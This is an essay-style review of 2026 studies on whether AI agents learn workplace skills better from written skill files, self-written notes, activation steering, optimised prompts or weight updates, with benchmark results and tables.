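Li and colleagues built 87 tasks from 400 submissions, in fields from geoscience to office work. They estimated that 81 of the tasks would each take a specialist more than an hour. Each task came with an automatic test of the result and at least one skill file written by a person. The files had to come from public collections or earlier experience, and could not contain the answer. The task's instructions never mentioned the files, so the agent had to find them.

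The researchers ran 18 combinations of model and agent software on every task, three times with the files and three times without. The files raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out that the set of tasks has changed since the benchmark's first release, so scores from different versions are not comparable.

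This resembles the handover test, with a model in place of the stranger, and some of the experts' ability did transfer. One task was to identify river stations at risk of flooding. Without the file, agents tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and passed 1.9% of the time. The file named the US Geological Survey's method and the function that computes it, and the pass rate rose to 68.5%. The models had probably seen this method in training. If so, the file gave them the right maxim at the right moment, which Ryle's bad chess player lacked.

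The ten files that helped most contained scripts with sensible default settings, named the right source of data and its quirks, and gave the exact format that the automatic test checked for. The format is closer to context than to skill, because an expert from another workplace would not know it, just as they would not know that the finance director sends back rounded figures. So part of the 16.6-point gain probably came from telling the agent the format this particular test required.

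Files helped most in natural science (28.8 points) and much less in office work (12.6) and software engineering (11.6). Li and colleagues think the models had already learned more about software in training.

On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with the skill files. Some files prescribed a heavy method where a simple one would have worked, some replaced a better approach the model would have taken by itself, and some sent the agent to a tool it could not debug. Scores rose by only 0.7 points on the five tasks with the longest documentation, compared with about 20 points on tasks with short or medium-length files. Five tasks are too few to be sure, but skill files that try to cover everything seem to work poorly.

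### Files that models write for themselves

Li and colleagues also had three agents write their own skill files and then solve the tasks with only those files.

| Agent | No file | Its own file | Files written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

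The researchers read a small sample of the runs to find out why. Often the agent never opened the file it had written. In one case, writing the file used up the whole run. In another, the agent had to work out an object's mass from a 3D scan. Its file said the measurements were in millimetres and included a script to convert them. The agent ran the script and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The human-written file warned against assuming millimetres. Li and colleagues later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too, so the answer may have been defensible, but the agent had still stopped checking its guess after writing it in the file.

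These agents wrote their files before doing the work, so the result is weak evidence about what an agent with experience could write.

In *SkillLearnBench*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) let the agents practise a little. They prepared 20 tasks in 100 versions, such as filling in different court forms. Six models wrote skill files after seeing one version of each task, and a single agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used the files on all the versions.

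| Source of the file | Versions solved |
|---|---|
| No file | 10.2% |
| Written in one go | 30.4% |
| Revised after the model's own attempt | 31.1% |
| Revised after failed attempts, with hints from a teacher | 27.5% |
| Written with Anthropic's tool for making skill files | 27.3% |
| Written by people | 74.5% |

The models' own files helped here. But Zhong and colleagues had chosen tasks that the agent usually failed without a file, so a bad file could do little harm. They had also confirmed that an agent could solve every version with the human-written file, which inflates the 74.5%.

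The models' files were incomplete, covering about 40% of the key points by an AI judge's count, against 93% for the files written by people. The models' files were also almost entirely prose, and about 1% or fewer included scripts, compared with a third of the human files. They were not too narrow, since they worked about as well on new versions of a task as on the version they came from.

Accuracy kept improving with practice only when the model got information from someone else. Zhong and colleagues extended the experiment to four rounds on office tasks, with Sonnet 4.6 writing the files. When the model learned only from its own attempts, accuracy rose after one revision and then fell sharply. Accuracy rose through all four rounds when the model could question a teacher who had the human-written file and gave hints without revealing it. Kahneman and Klein's second condition for reliable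 judgment, long practice with clear feedback, seems to apply to writing procedures too.

### Logs, procedures and labelled failures

An agent that has done a task several times could keep a record of what it did or write a procedure based on that record. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. The researchers collected successful and failed runs from agents attempting sets of command-line tasks. They then gave agents on new runs a cleaned-up log of the old runs, a skill file condensed from the same log, or nothing.

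Agents succeeded 61.9% of the time with the files, 55.9% with the logs and 59.1% with neither. They did about six points better with the files than with the logs, although both contained the same experience. The logs included dead ends and long explorations, and agents that had them ran out of time more often. The files improved on having neither by less than three points on average, but that average includes files made entirely from failures. On the Terminal-Bench 2 benchmark, Codex succeeded 59% of the time with neither, 75% with a file based on five successful runs and 52% with a file based on five failures.

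The files also worked better when the model writing them knew which runs had succeeded. In one comparison, Gemini's files came from three successful runs and two failed ones. The agent later succeeded 75% of the time when those runs had been labelled, but only 40% when they hadn't. Not knowing which runs succeeded would be a serious problem at the accounts desk, where an undiscovered padded bill would look like a success.

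Jiang and colleagues also had an AI model sort the runs by what went wrong. The table gives each problem as a share of all runs.

| What went wrong | No file | Skill file |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the software | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| Output in the wrong format | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| Wrong algorithm or logic | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| Work not tested by running it | 12.5% | 11.7% |
| Guidance misapplied or ignored | 0.8% | 10.0% |

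The files nearly eliminated set-up problems and halved formatting errors. They made little difference when the agent misunderstood the problem or never tested its program. They also introduced a new kind of failure, in which the agent followed the file mechanically, missed a condition in it or did not use the file at all. The labels are imperfect, since 0.8% of runs without a file were labelled as misusing one, but mislabelling alone can't explain the increase to 10% in runs with a file.

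In 65.7% of runs with a file, the AI model classified the file as having worked by giving the agent an order of steps, a checklist or a sequence of tools, and in only 4.5% by supplying a missing fact. That 4.5% would probably be higher for files written by people. These files came from the models' own runs, so they could hardly contain a fact that no model had found, whereas the flood file contained expert knowledge from outside. The agents also seem to have been tested on the tasks their files came from, so the experiment measures how well they repeat a job rather than handle a new one.

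#### Finding the right file

In most of these studies, the agent had the right file and few others to choose from. Jiang and colleagues also gave agents collections of 5 to 100 files. About 30% of the files that agents used were right for the task when the collection had five files, compared with 3% when it had a hundred. Yet agents solved about as many tasks, 36% with the small collection and 39% with the large one. They usually opened a right file along with many others, and some of the others may have helped.

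A search program that picked the best match from a hundred files was right 93% of the time when the other files covered different subjects, but 53% of the time when they covered similar ones. A company with separate files for paying, reconciling and disputing invoices should therefore expect some mix-ups. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) describes a benchmark that will test agents with whole libraries of files and with memory from earlier work, which is closer to how companies use agents. The benchmark has no results yet.

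### Moving a file to another task, role or model

The relocation test can be applied to skill files as well as to people. Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026) built the AFTER benchmark for this purpose in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*. It has 382 workplace tasks, 22 skill files and six roles, including project manager, data scientist and software engineer.

The files helped only slightly when a model answered each task in a single attempt, without tools. They raised the share of tasks it fully solved by 2.8 points on average, even counting the better of two files for each model. When an AI model revised the files once, based on what had gone wrong, the share rose another 3.7 to 6.7 points. Li and colleagues found a much larger gain, perhaps because their agents could run scripts and check their work, though the tasks also differed.

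Skill files learned on one set of tasks often didn't help on others. Belikova and colleagues tested five systems that rewrite skill files after each batch of work, using tasks involving PDFs, spreadsheets and presentations. With narrow experience, one system scored 14.9 points higher on the tasks it had practised but 2.7 points lower on new ones, and none of the five gained more than 2.5 points on new tasks. With more varied experience, two systems improved clearly on new tasks, by 8.3 and 18 points, while the other three changed by between −3.9 and +2.

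Files transferred worse between roles. A PDF-handling file developed on project managers' tasks improved results on those tasks by 11.7 points, and one developed on data scientists' tasks improved results on theirs by 6.2. Swapping the two files lowered results by 4.8 to 7.5 points. Project managers mostly needed summaries for executives, while data scientists needed to extract the data. By the relocation test, some of what these files contained was context about one role's work, although it would usually be called a skill for handling PDFs.

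Moving files between models worked better. Files based on runs by several models reached 73.1% when other models used them, while files based on a single model's runs reached 36.0% to 59.4%. Weaker models' runs produced more transferable files than stronger models' runs, and Belikova and colleagues suggest that imperfect attempts contain useful lessons. A procedure based on one model's runs may depend on that model's habits, just as the analyst's notes might leave out what she does without thinking.

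### Files that agents revise as they work

The experiment in *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these to the analyst's twelve weeks. An agent worked through 100 related tasks in one field, from easy to hard. After each task it received feedback and could write or revise its skill files before the next. The fields were health care, law, mathematics, finance and office work, and the models were GPT-4o, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model also did every task with its memory wiped beforehand.

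Experience helped in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and field, and improved scores by 16.9% on average. To test how much of this gain came from the files, Guan and colleagues ran GPT-5.3-Codex on law, finance and health care with the same tasks and feedback, but did not let it write any files. The agent could still learn from the earlier tasks in its context window.

| What the agent kept | Average score (maximum 1) |
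|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.466 |
| Earlier tasks and feedback | 0.605 |
| Earlier tasks and feedback, plus skill files | 0.602 |

On average, writing files added nothing to in-context learning, but the effect depended on how answers were graded. Files helped in law and finance when the answer had to match exactly. They also doubled the score, from 0.25 to 0.5, on health care tasks where a program tested the result. In-context learning alone did better in all three fields on open-ended answers that an AI judge graded against a list of criteria. Guan and colleagues suspect that the files had become too closely fitted to earlier criteria.

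The comparison may be unfair to files because a history of 100 tasks is still small enough for the agent to use. A year of invoices would not be, and a short file might then be the only practical way to keep the lessons. Weaker models were also bad at limiting the number of files they wrote. GPT-4o wrote 384 files over the five fields and seldom reused them, while GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 205 and reused them more often.

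### When an agent reads a step and skips it

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Procedural Memory*, describe a "text-action disconnect", in which an agent reads a workflow, seems to understand it, and then omits steps in the middle. They argue that this happens because putting a procedure into words loses some of what makes it work, although text works well for facts such as a user's preferences. They cite research on procedural memory in people.

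Their remedy is to store the procedure inside the model's own way of representing things, without changing the weights. It uses activations, the numbers a model computes on the way from input to output, in these steps:

1. Save old attempts at many tasks, both successful and failed.
2. Record the model's activations on the good attempts and the bad ones. If every attempt failed, compare the useful steps with the useless ones, such as repeating the same command.
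3. When a new task arrives, find the most similar old tasks and work out the direction, v, that leads from the bad activations to the good ones.
4. While the model works, add a little of that direction to its activations: h′ = h + αv, where h is the original activation and α sets the strength.

Researchers call this activation steering. It takes up no space in the context window, and the agent still has fixed weights.

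Zhao and colleagues tested it on three small models in four simulated environments, including household chores and online shopping. These are the average scores for the largest model, Qwen3-8B:

| What the model received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.6 |
| Steering | 36.3 |
| Written workflows | 37.9 |
| Both | 41.9 |

Written workflows beat steering on average for all three models, which fits poorly with the paper's argument that text is weak. Combining the two gave the best average each time, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the text supplies the plan while steering keeps the model to it. The scores don't establish this, because steering also brings in information from other old tasks and might have helped in some other way. Showing that the disconnect had shrunk would require counting skipped steps with and without steering.

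Large models may have less of this problem. Jiang and colleagues' far stronger agents still misapplied or ignored their files in 10% of runs, but misjudging whether a step applies needs a different remedy from forgetting the step. Steering also requires access to the model's activations, which companies that rent a model from a provider generally don't have.

### Training the file instead of the model

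Microsoft Research's *SkillOpt* (2026) makes the strongest case for written procedures. Its method trains the skill file and leaves the model unchanged. The agent attempts a batch of practice tasks with the current file, and a separate model reads the results and proposes a few small additions, deletions or replacements. The program tries the revised file on a different set of tasks and keeps it only if the score goes up. It also saves the rejected edits so that the separate model doesn't propose them again.

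SkillOpt is a form of practice in which the lessons go into a page-long text file instead of the weights. Microsoft tested it on six benchmarks covering spreadsheets, office documents, mathematics and other work, using tasks that the program had not used to develop the file (*SkillOpt*, 2026). With GPT-5.5, the average score rose from 58.8 without a file to 82.3 with one, and the spreadsheet score rose from 41.8 to 80.7. Across 52 combinations of benchmark, model and software, SkillOpt did at least as well as every alternative, including files written by people.

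The files were short, with a median of about 920 tokens, and only one to four edits passed the checks. They also worked well outside the tool they were developed in. A file for spreadsheet tasks developed in Codex raised the score in Claude Code from 22.1 to 81.8, slightly higher than the score with a file developed in Claude Code.

On OfficeQA, a set of questions about office documents, one accepted edit to the file produced a gain of 39 points. A bookkeeper could improve that much from one sentence only if she could already do the work and was getting something specific wrong, such as the form of the answer. The agent's gain is real, but it may have come from learning the benchmark's conventions. In that case, the file supplied context rather than skill, and the agent would need to learn new context for a different test.

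Other researchers got weaker results. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) reports a rerun of SkillOpt with two newer models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-Luna, on three benchmarks of longer tasks. Across the six pairings of model and benchmark, the trained file did better than the starting file in two, the same in one and worse in three, with changes in success rate ranging from −11.1 to +5.6 points. Microsoft's headline gains are measured against using no file, which is an easier comparison, but an 11-point loss is still hard to reconcile with files that only ever improve. An edit kept because it helps on one set of tasks may not help on the next.

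This kind of editing may also miss useful information. *SKILL.PNG* (2026) describes a method that stores a procedure as an image. A program adjusts the pixels until a model with fixed weights does better on practice tasks. The images significantly beat SkillOpt's text in nine of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and used at most 256 tokens where the text used roughly 900 to 2,000. Adding an image to a text file raised scores by 6 to 15 points on three of the four benchmarks. One explanation is that part of a procedure can't be put into words. A simpler one is that better sentences exist but nobody has found them, because rewriting sentences is a less efficient search than adjusting pixels by small amounts.

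### How much skill the text has carried

Written procedures have been best at conveying the order of steps. Jiang and colleagues' files mostly supplied that order, which explains much of the gain on the flood task, where agents could do the right calculation but had been choosing the wrong one. In Anderson's theory, a person would have to compile those steps through practice to do them quickly, but a model can follow the list quickly from the start.

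Checks also carry over when a program can run them or the file gives an exact condition, such as a total that must match. They work much less well as general advice. An instruction to be careful probably won't help an agent that doesn't think to run its own program.

Runnable code may be the most reliable part of a written procedure, because the agent doesn't have to turn instructions into actions. The evidence for this is indirect. Scripts are common in the files that helped most and almost absent from the ones models wrote, but the files people wrote were also more complete in other ways, and none of these studies gave agents the same file with and without its scripts. The millimetre script also shows that code can repeat a wrong assumption as reliably as a right one.

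None of these studies shows agents gaining judgment from text. Most of their tasks had an automatic test, which leaves out most of the cases where judgment matters. Where an AI judge graded open-ended answers, agents did worse with files than with the plain history. Agents with good files still failed to notice that a procedure didn't apply. Li and colleagues propose that every file should state its limits and give a simpler fallback. That would help with limits the file's author can foresee, such as a bankrupt supplier. In unforeseen cases, the agent has to use the judgment it already has to recognise that something is unusual, even if the file includes the instruction "take anything unusual to the finance manager".

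## Notes compared with weight updates

Studies of skill files leave the model's weights unchanged, so they can't show whether training on the same experience would have helped more. Lenton and colleagues compared the two approaches on Continual-ARC, their benchmark of recurring puzzles. Stored programs and good notes saved a lot of effort on kinds of puzzle the agent had already seen but almost none on new kinds, and only a weight update clearly helped on both.

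### How the benchmark works

Each puzzle shows a grid of coloured cells, and the solver must apply a rule to produce another grid, such as drawing diagonal lines from every coloured cell. The solver has to work out the rule from examples. The rules involve little more than shapes, positions and counting, so knowledge of a trade doesn't help.

The learner works through a stream of 200 puzzles, eight for each of 25 rules. About four rules are in use at a time. A rule comes up a few times, disappears and returns later, in one case after a gap of 141 puzzles. A label identifies the returning rule. The grid is always new, so the learner can reuse a saved rule but not a saved answer.

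For each puzzle, the learner can ask for up to eight demonstrations (solved examples of the same rule) and submit up to eight wrong answers. It finds out only whether an answer was right. Each demonstration and each wrong answer uses one point of a 16-point budget. Failing to solve the puzzle uses the whole budget, however little help the learner asked for. A learner that asks for two demonstrations, gets one answer wrong and then succeeds has used 3 points, or about 19% of the budget.

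A strong model would spend little even if it learned nothing along the way. The researchers therefore ran a second copy of each learner and wiped its memory before every puzzle. If the wiped copy spends U₀ on average and the learner spends U, the share saved is

S = (U₀ − U) ÷ U₀.

The researchers calculated S on two tests after the stream, with the learner frozen so that it could not learn during the tests. One test had 100 new puzzles based on the 25 known rules. The other, a new-case test, had 100 puzzles based on rules the learner had never seen. On the known rules, the model with trained weights used 36.0% of its budget and its wiped copy used 84.0%, a saving of (84.0 − 36.0) ÷ 84.0, or 0.57. On the new rules, they used 60.4% and 84.7%, a saving of 0.29.

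During the stream itself, no learner can avoid paying the first time it meets a rule. The measure there is the share learned,

L = (U₀ − U) ÷ (U₀ − U*),

where U* is what a learner with perfect memory would spend, paying the wiped copy's price on the first puzzle for each rule and nothing afterwards. Suppose the wiped copy spends 80% of the budget, perfect memory would spend 10%, and the learner spends 50%. It has then learned 30 ÷ 70, or 0.43, of what it could have. The model with trained weights also scored 0.43, with a 95% interval of 0.33 to 0.54.

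### What notes and programs saved

Most of the experiments used Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with 9 billion parameters, and GLM-5.3 Flash, a much stronger model that also served as the small model's teacher. Both worked through agent software called prime-agent, which can store notes and run code.

Two simpler methods served as comparisons. One kept every demonstration the model had paid for and showed it again for free when the rule returned. The other asked the model to write a Python program for each rule, saved the program if it reproduced the demonstrations, and ran it on later puzzles. The researchers also wrote expert guidance telling the agent to write, check, save and reuse such programs by itself.

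These are the shares that Qwen3.5-9B saved, with 95% intervals in brackets. Where an interval includes zero, the saving may be chance.

| What the learner kept | Known rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −0.01 (−0.04 to 0.03) | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.03) |
| Its own notes, with expert guidance | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.13) | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.03) |
| Demonstrations | 0.37 (0.26 to 0.51) | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.03) |
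| One program per rule | 0.65 (0.46 to 0.86) | 0.03 (−0.02 to 0.09) |
| The teacher's notes, with expert guidance for both models | 0.34 (0.26 to 0.42) | −0.05 (−0.10 to 0.00) |
| Everything the teacher saved, loaded into the context window | 0.64 (0.55 to 0.72) | 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.07) |
| Trained weights | 0.57 (0.48 to 0.67) | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.35) |

Stored programs did at least as well as trained weights on the known rules. They did better in absolute terms, since the learner with programs used 22.4% of its budget on those rules, compared with 36.0% for the learner with trained weights.

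GLM-5.3 Flash followed the expert guidance well. With it, the model saved 0.74 (0.64 to 0.84) on known rules but only 0.07 (−0.02 to 0.16) on new ones. Without it, the model saved 0.25 on known rules and 0.08 (0.03 to 0.12) on new ones. This last gain was small, and the researchers could confirm it only after playing the test dozens of times.

The unguided notes did so little partly because the software seldom showed them to the model. GLM-5.3 Flash wrote a description of each of the 25 rules. But prime-agent listed at most six notes at the start of each puzzle, and it chose them before it had any information about the puzzle's rule. The right note appeared in only 40 of the 154 puzzles for which one existed. The model used 10.6% of its budget on those 40 puzzles, compared with 23.7% on the others. An accounts agent would have the same problem if its software loaded six notes each morning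 before the invoices arrived.

Better retrieval would not explain the results on new rules. A program that solves one puzzle can't solve another, just as a note about the packaging supplier is no help with a bankrupt joiner. General lessons might help, though, and the researchers tried several ways of passing them on:

- They asked the teacher to write the small model a letter with whatever would help most on future puzzles, including unfamiliar ones. The letter was about 1,800 tokens long and stayed in the context window throughout. It saved nothing on new rules.
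- They told GLM-5.3 Flash to build up a library of small functions that several puzzles could share. The model ended up with 75 functions, but mostly stored a whole solution under a function's name. Only one function served two programs.
- They gave GLM-5.3 Flash the 131 ready-made functions that the stream's rules use. These came from Re-ARC, Michael Hodel's earlier project for generating new puzzles from known rules. The model used them in fewer than one puzzle in ten and saved nothing on new rules (−0.06, with an interval of −0.17 to 0.04).

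The last result is the strongest evidence here that missing content was not the only problem with the notes, because the model was given the building blocks and did not use them.

### Teaching the small model

The successful weight update used an imitation method called DAgger, which works like this:

1. The small model, or student, plays a puzzle through the agent software.
2. For each moment at which the student had to reply, the teacher writes the reply it would have given, including its reasoning. The teacher also reads a page of advice on how to play, which the student never sees.
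3. A program trains the student to give the teacher's reply in that situation. It uses all the games so far, except for one in ten that it holds back to check whether the training is helping.
4. The student plays on with the updated weights, and the cycle repeats.

The training kept the original weights fixed and adjusted only a LoRA adapter, a much smaller set of numbers that modifies their effect. The model replaces each large table of weights W with W + BA, where A and B are the narrow tables that make up the adapter.

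The teacher wrote 21,047 replies for the 200 puzzles, totaling 21.3 million tokens. Training took 263 GPU hours and cost $1,182, and the teacher's replies cost another $71. That comes to about $6 per puzzle, not counting the cost of running the student.

The trained student solved 47 to 52 of the 100 puzzles with new rules, depending on the attempt, and the untrained student solved 13 to 26. But some of this gain came from learning to use the agent software. The untrained student gave up on about two-thirds of the test puzzles, mostly because it failed to write replies that the software could read. Without the software, it solved about 31 and used only about 73% of its budget on the new rules. Compared with that, the trained student's 60.4% is a saving of about 17%, well below the headline 29%.

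Reading the teacher's page of advice also helped the untrained student, which solved 22 to 33 of the puzzles with new rules and saved 0.09. Training saved a further 0.19 (0.13 to 0.26). The student therefore gained some general skill from text, about a third of what the training achieved, and the advice probably helped it with the software as well as the puzzles.

### Practice or teaching

The student practised by playing every puzzle itself, and the training used the situations it got into, including those that followed its own mistakes. But it learned from what a stronger model would have done in those situations. This would be like a senior bookkeeper sitting beside the analyst at the accounts desk and showing her the right next step every time, with the reasons. The student had both things Ryle thought learners needed, exercises and someone to correct them.

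Patel's argument needs something harder, which is an agent that improves from its own successes and failures as his video editors did. Lenton and colleagues tried two other ways of training the student, and neither worked reliably:

- In one, the student learned by reinforcement from whether it solved each puzzle. It could learn only from games it won, and it stalled after a few early wins.
- In the other, called self-distillation, the software showed the student the teacher's move and trained it to play the same way without seeing it. The student often took the displayed move for one it had already made. It learned that mistake and played worse than before training.

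The researchers describe both as first attempts and report them briefly, so the failures are weak evidence about what reinforcement can do. A weak model that solves few puzzles gets few successes to learn from, and a stronger one would get more. Still, the only training that worked required a teacher. A company could use a strong model to teach a cheaper one its work, but it couldn't teach the strongest model this way, and that model probably does the hardest jobs.

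The comparison with notes is fair in that the same teacher wrote the notes and trained the weights, but the amounts of text were unequal. Training used 21.3 million tokens of the teacher's replies, about 240 times the 89,000 tokens of files that the student read in the largest notes experiment. Those replies would have filled the student's context window 162 times. If the student gained more from training mainly because it saw so many worked examples, that is a real advantage of weight updates, and it is then unclear whether a much larger context window would close the gap.

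The result also has more ordinary limits:

- The tests used puzzles with clear right answers. An office has few problems of that kind beyond reconciliation, and the benchmark has nothing like a manager's preferences or an undetected fraud.
- All the main results come from one stream of 25 rules. The intervals allow for differences between rules but not for how the training might have turned out on another run.
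- The researchers trained only the small model. They did test a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on harder puzzles, where stored programs saved 0.92 on known rules and nothing on new ones, but they did not train its weights.
- The puzzles are public, so the models may have met some before. Comparing each learner with its wiped copy removes most of this problem.
- Some of prime-agent's features failed to load during these runs. When the researchers replayed some games with the features working, the costs did not change measurably.
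- Lenton and colleagues work for Unify, a company that builds agent systems. They had an AI assistant draft the paper, write most of the code and compute the analyses, though they reviewed its work and released the records.

### Which updates suit which changes

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compared a wider range of updates on another small model, Qwen3-8B. Of its eight methods, two rewrote the instructions in the model's prompt, four trained all the weights, and two compressed what the model had read into small or temporary changes to the model.

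In one experiment, the model learned three unrelated jobs in turn, with 500 examples of each: using software tools, answering finance questions and answering biology questions. This is the standard way to provoke catastrophic forgetting. A network's knowledge all sits in the same weights, and training on biology moves them in whatever direction improves the biology answers. Nothing in ordinary training protects the finance answers. The usual measure is backward transfer, which is the average, over all the earlier jobs, of

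score at the end − score just after learning that job.

If the model's score on tools falls from 60% to 45% by the end, and its score on finance rises from 50% to 55%, backward transfer is (−15 + 5) ÷ 2, or −5 points. A negative figure means the model has forgotten more than it gained on its earlier jobs.

Updating text can also cause forgetting. GEPA, one of the prompt-writing methods, improved the model's finance results by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared when GEPA rewrote the same prompt for biology. This happened partly because it used one prompt for both subjects. A company that kept a separate skill file for each job would not overwrite the finance file while working on biology.

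The most stable method trained the weights and used the previous version of the model as a teacher, which kept the new version from drifting too far. It was the only one of the eight methods to finish all three jobs at or above its starting scores.

The same method did badly when facts changed. The researchers trained the model on facts that had changed across four monthly snapshots of Wikipedia, then tested it on both changed and unchanged facts, scoring it from 0 to 1. Under the stable method, the score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GEPA reached the highest score on changed facts, 0.24, but its score on unchanged facts also fell, from 0.32 to 0.26. Of the weight updates, reinforcement learning was best at adding new facts without losing old ones, though its average gain was only 1.6 points.

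For a company, these results favour keeping context in text, where a new approval threshold can replace the old one. They suggest that weight updates are better suited to jobs that stay the same. But every method scored low on facts, and none of the eight looked facts up in a file, as an accounts agent would.

A test with an email program came closer to office work. Each step depended on the one before. For example, an agent might create a label, rename it and then apply it to a message. A playbook of lessons from earlier attempts raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success on three-step sequences from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training raised the 8-billion-parameter model from zero to 40.0%. The two methods ran on different models, so the figures don't show which method helps more. The smaller model had also trained on a stronger agent's successful attempts, so an expert was again teaching it. On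 ten-step sequences, both models' success was close to zero.

### Separating facts from skill inside the weights

Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026) found signs in *Knowledge is Not Enough* that weight updates store context and skill in largely separate places. If both were stored in the same place, a company could not change one without disturbing the other. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the facts in five long documents, and then used reinforcement learning to make it better at answering questions about them.

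The changes from the two stages had a cosine similarity close to zero in almost every layer. Cosine similarity is 1 if two changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. A value near zero means little by itself, because two random directions among millions of numbers are nearly always unrelated. But two separate rounds of fact training produced clearly similar changes, which makes the difference between fact training and reinforcement more convincing.

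Tang and colleagues then tried to move the skill from one set of facts to another. They subtracted the weights after fact training from the weights after reinforcement:

v = θ(facts, then reinforcement) − θ(facts only).

They called v a skill vector. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on the facts of a different subject and added v to its weights, without any reinforcement on the new subject.

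| Test | Fact training alone | With the skill vector |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about short passages | 39.7% | 56.9% |
| Questions about long documents | 30.1% | 38.1% |
| Using software tools, given only their names | 21.9% | 32.2% |

In the last test, v came only from practice with film-related tools, and it helped in all 20 other tool categories. This is like the relocation test, with a skill that carries over to a new subject.

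The skill is narrow, however. The model could not see the passages when it answered, so it partly learned to recall facts from its own weights. An accounts agent that can open the supplier's contract does not need that ability. The experiments also used only one family of small models, and Tang and colleagues say that larger ones may behave differently.

Reinforcement worked here but not on the puzzles, perhaps because the feedback was more useful. Here, another AI model judged the student's answers to questions about a document the student had just studied, whereas the puzzle student could learn only by winning whole games.

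### What weight updates cost

#### Forgetting

The puzzle student showed no measurable forgetting, even of rules it had not encountered for a long time, because each round of training replayed every earlier game. Replay of this kind is a common remedy for forgetting, but a company would have to keep all its old cases, and each full pass over them would take longer as the number of cases grows.

Tang and colleagues found that the order of training also matters. A model trained on new facts after reinforcement learning scored 30.3% on questions about ten long documents, slightly worse than a model trained only on the facts (32.9%). Adding the skill vector after the facts gave 44.6%. A company's facts change every week, long after its agent has learned its skills, so the company might have to rebuild the agent from the original model each time or keep the facts out of the weights.

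#### Scarce data from one workplace

The small model soon had little new to learn from training. Each of the later puzzles was followed by a round of training meant to improve the model, but only 25 of 177 rounds changed the adapter, and the rest wasted computing time.

More workplaces would supply more variety. When the student learned from two users at once, each with 25 rules of their own, the saving on new rules rose from 0.29 to 0.40. Four users gave no further gain at first (0.39), but retraining the student on all four users' games together raised the saving to 0.46 (0.40 to 0.53).

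If one model learns from many companies, it could reveal one company's data in its answers to another. For example, an accounts agent could show one customer another customer's bank details. Lenton and colleagues point out this risk but did not measure it, because their puzzles contain no private data.

#### Separate weights for each customer

To keep what a model learns from each company separate, a provider has to train different weights for each one, which gives up some of the savings from running one model for everyone. Adapters reduce this cost by letting customers share one copy of the large model, with a small adapter added for each, but the provider would still have to store and test thousands of adapters.

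An adapter also works only with the model it was trained for, so a company has to train a new one when the provider releases a new model. The company's notes and skill files can move to the new model straight away. A company can train a rented model only if the provider offers this. Lenton and colleagues couldn't train OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, whose weights are closed, so they tested it with notes alone.

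#### Changes that are hard to inspect or undo

A manager can read the accounts agent's notes, find the line with the old £5,000 threshold and change it. Nobody can read an adapter this way. If training taught the agent that small differences on foreign invoices never matter, the manager would find out only by thinking to test it on foreign invoices. An update can damage knowledge that nobody is checking, as when the model lost Wikipedia facts that had not changed.

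Testing each update before it goes live would catch some of this. The puzzle training kept a new adapter only if it did better on games held back from training, but a company with only sixty reconciliations has little to hold back. Undoing a bad lesson is also less precise than deleting a note. Lenton and colleagues kept every version of the adapter, so they could go back to any earlier one, but a company that went back would lose everything the agent had learned since then, including what was right.
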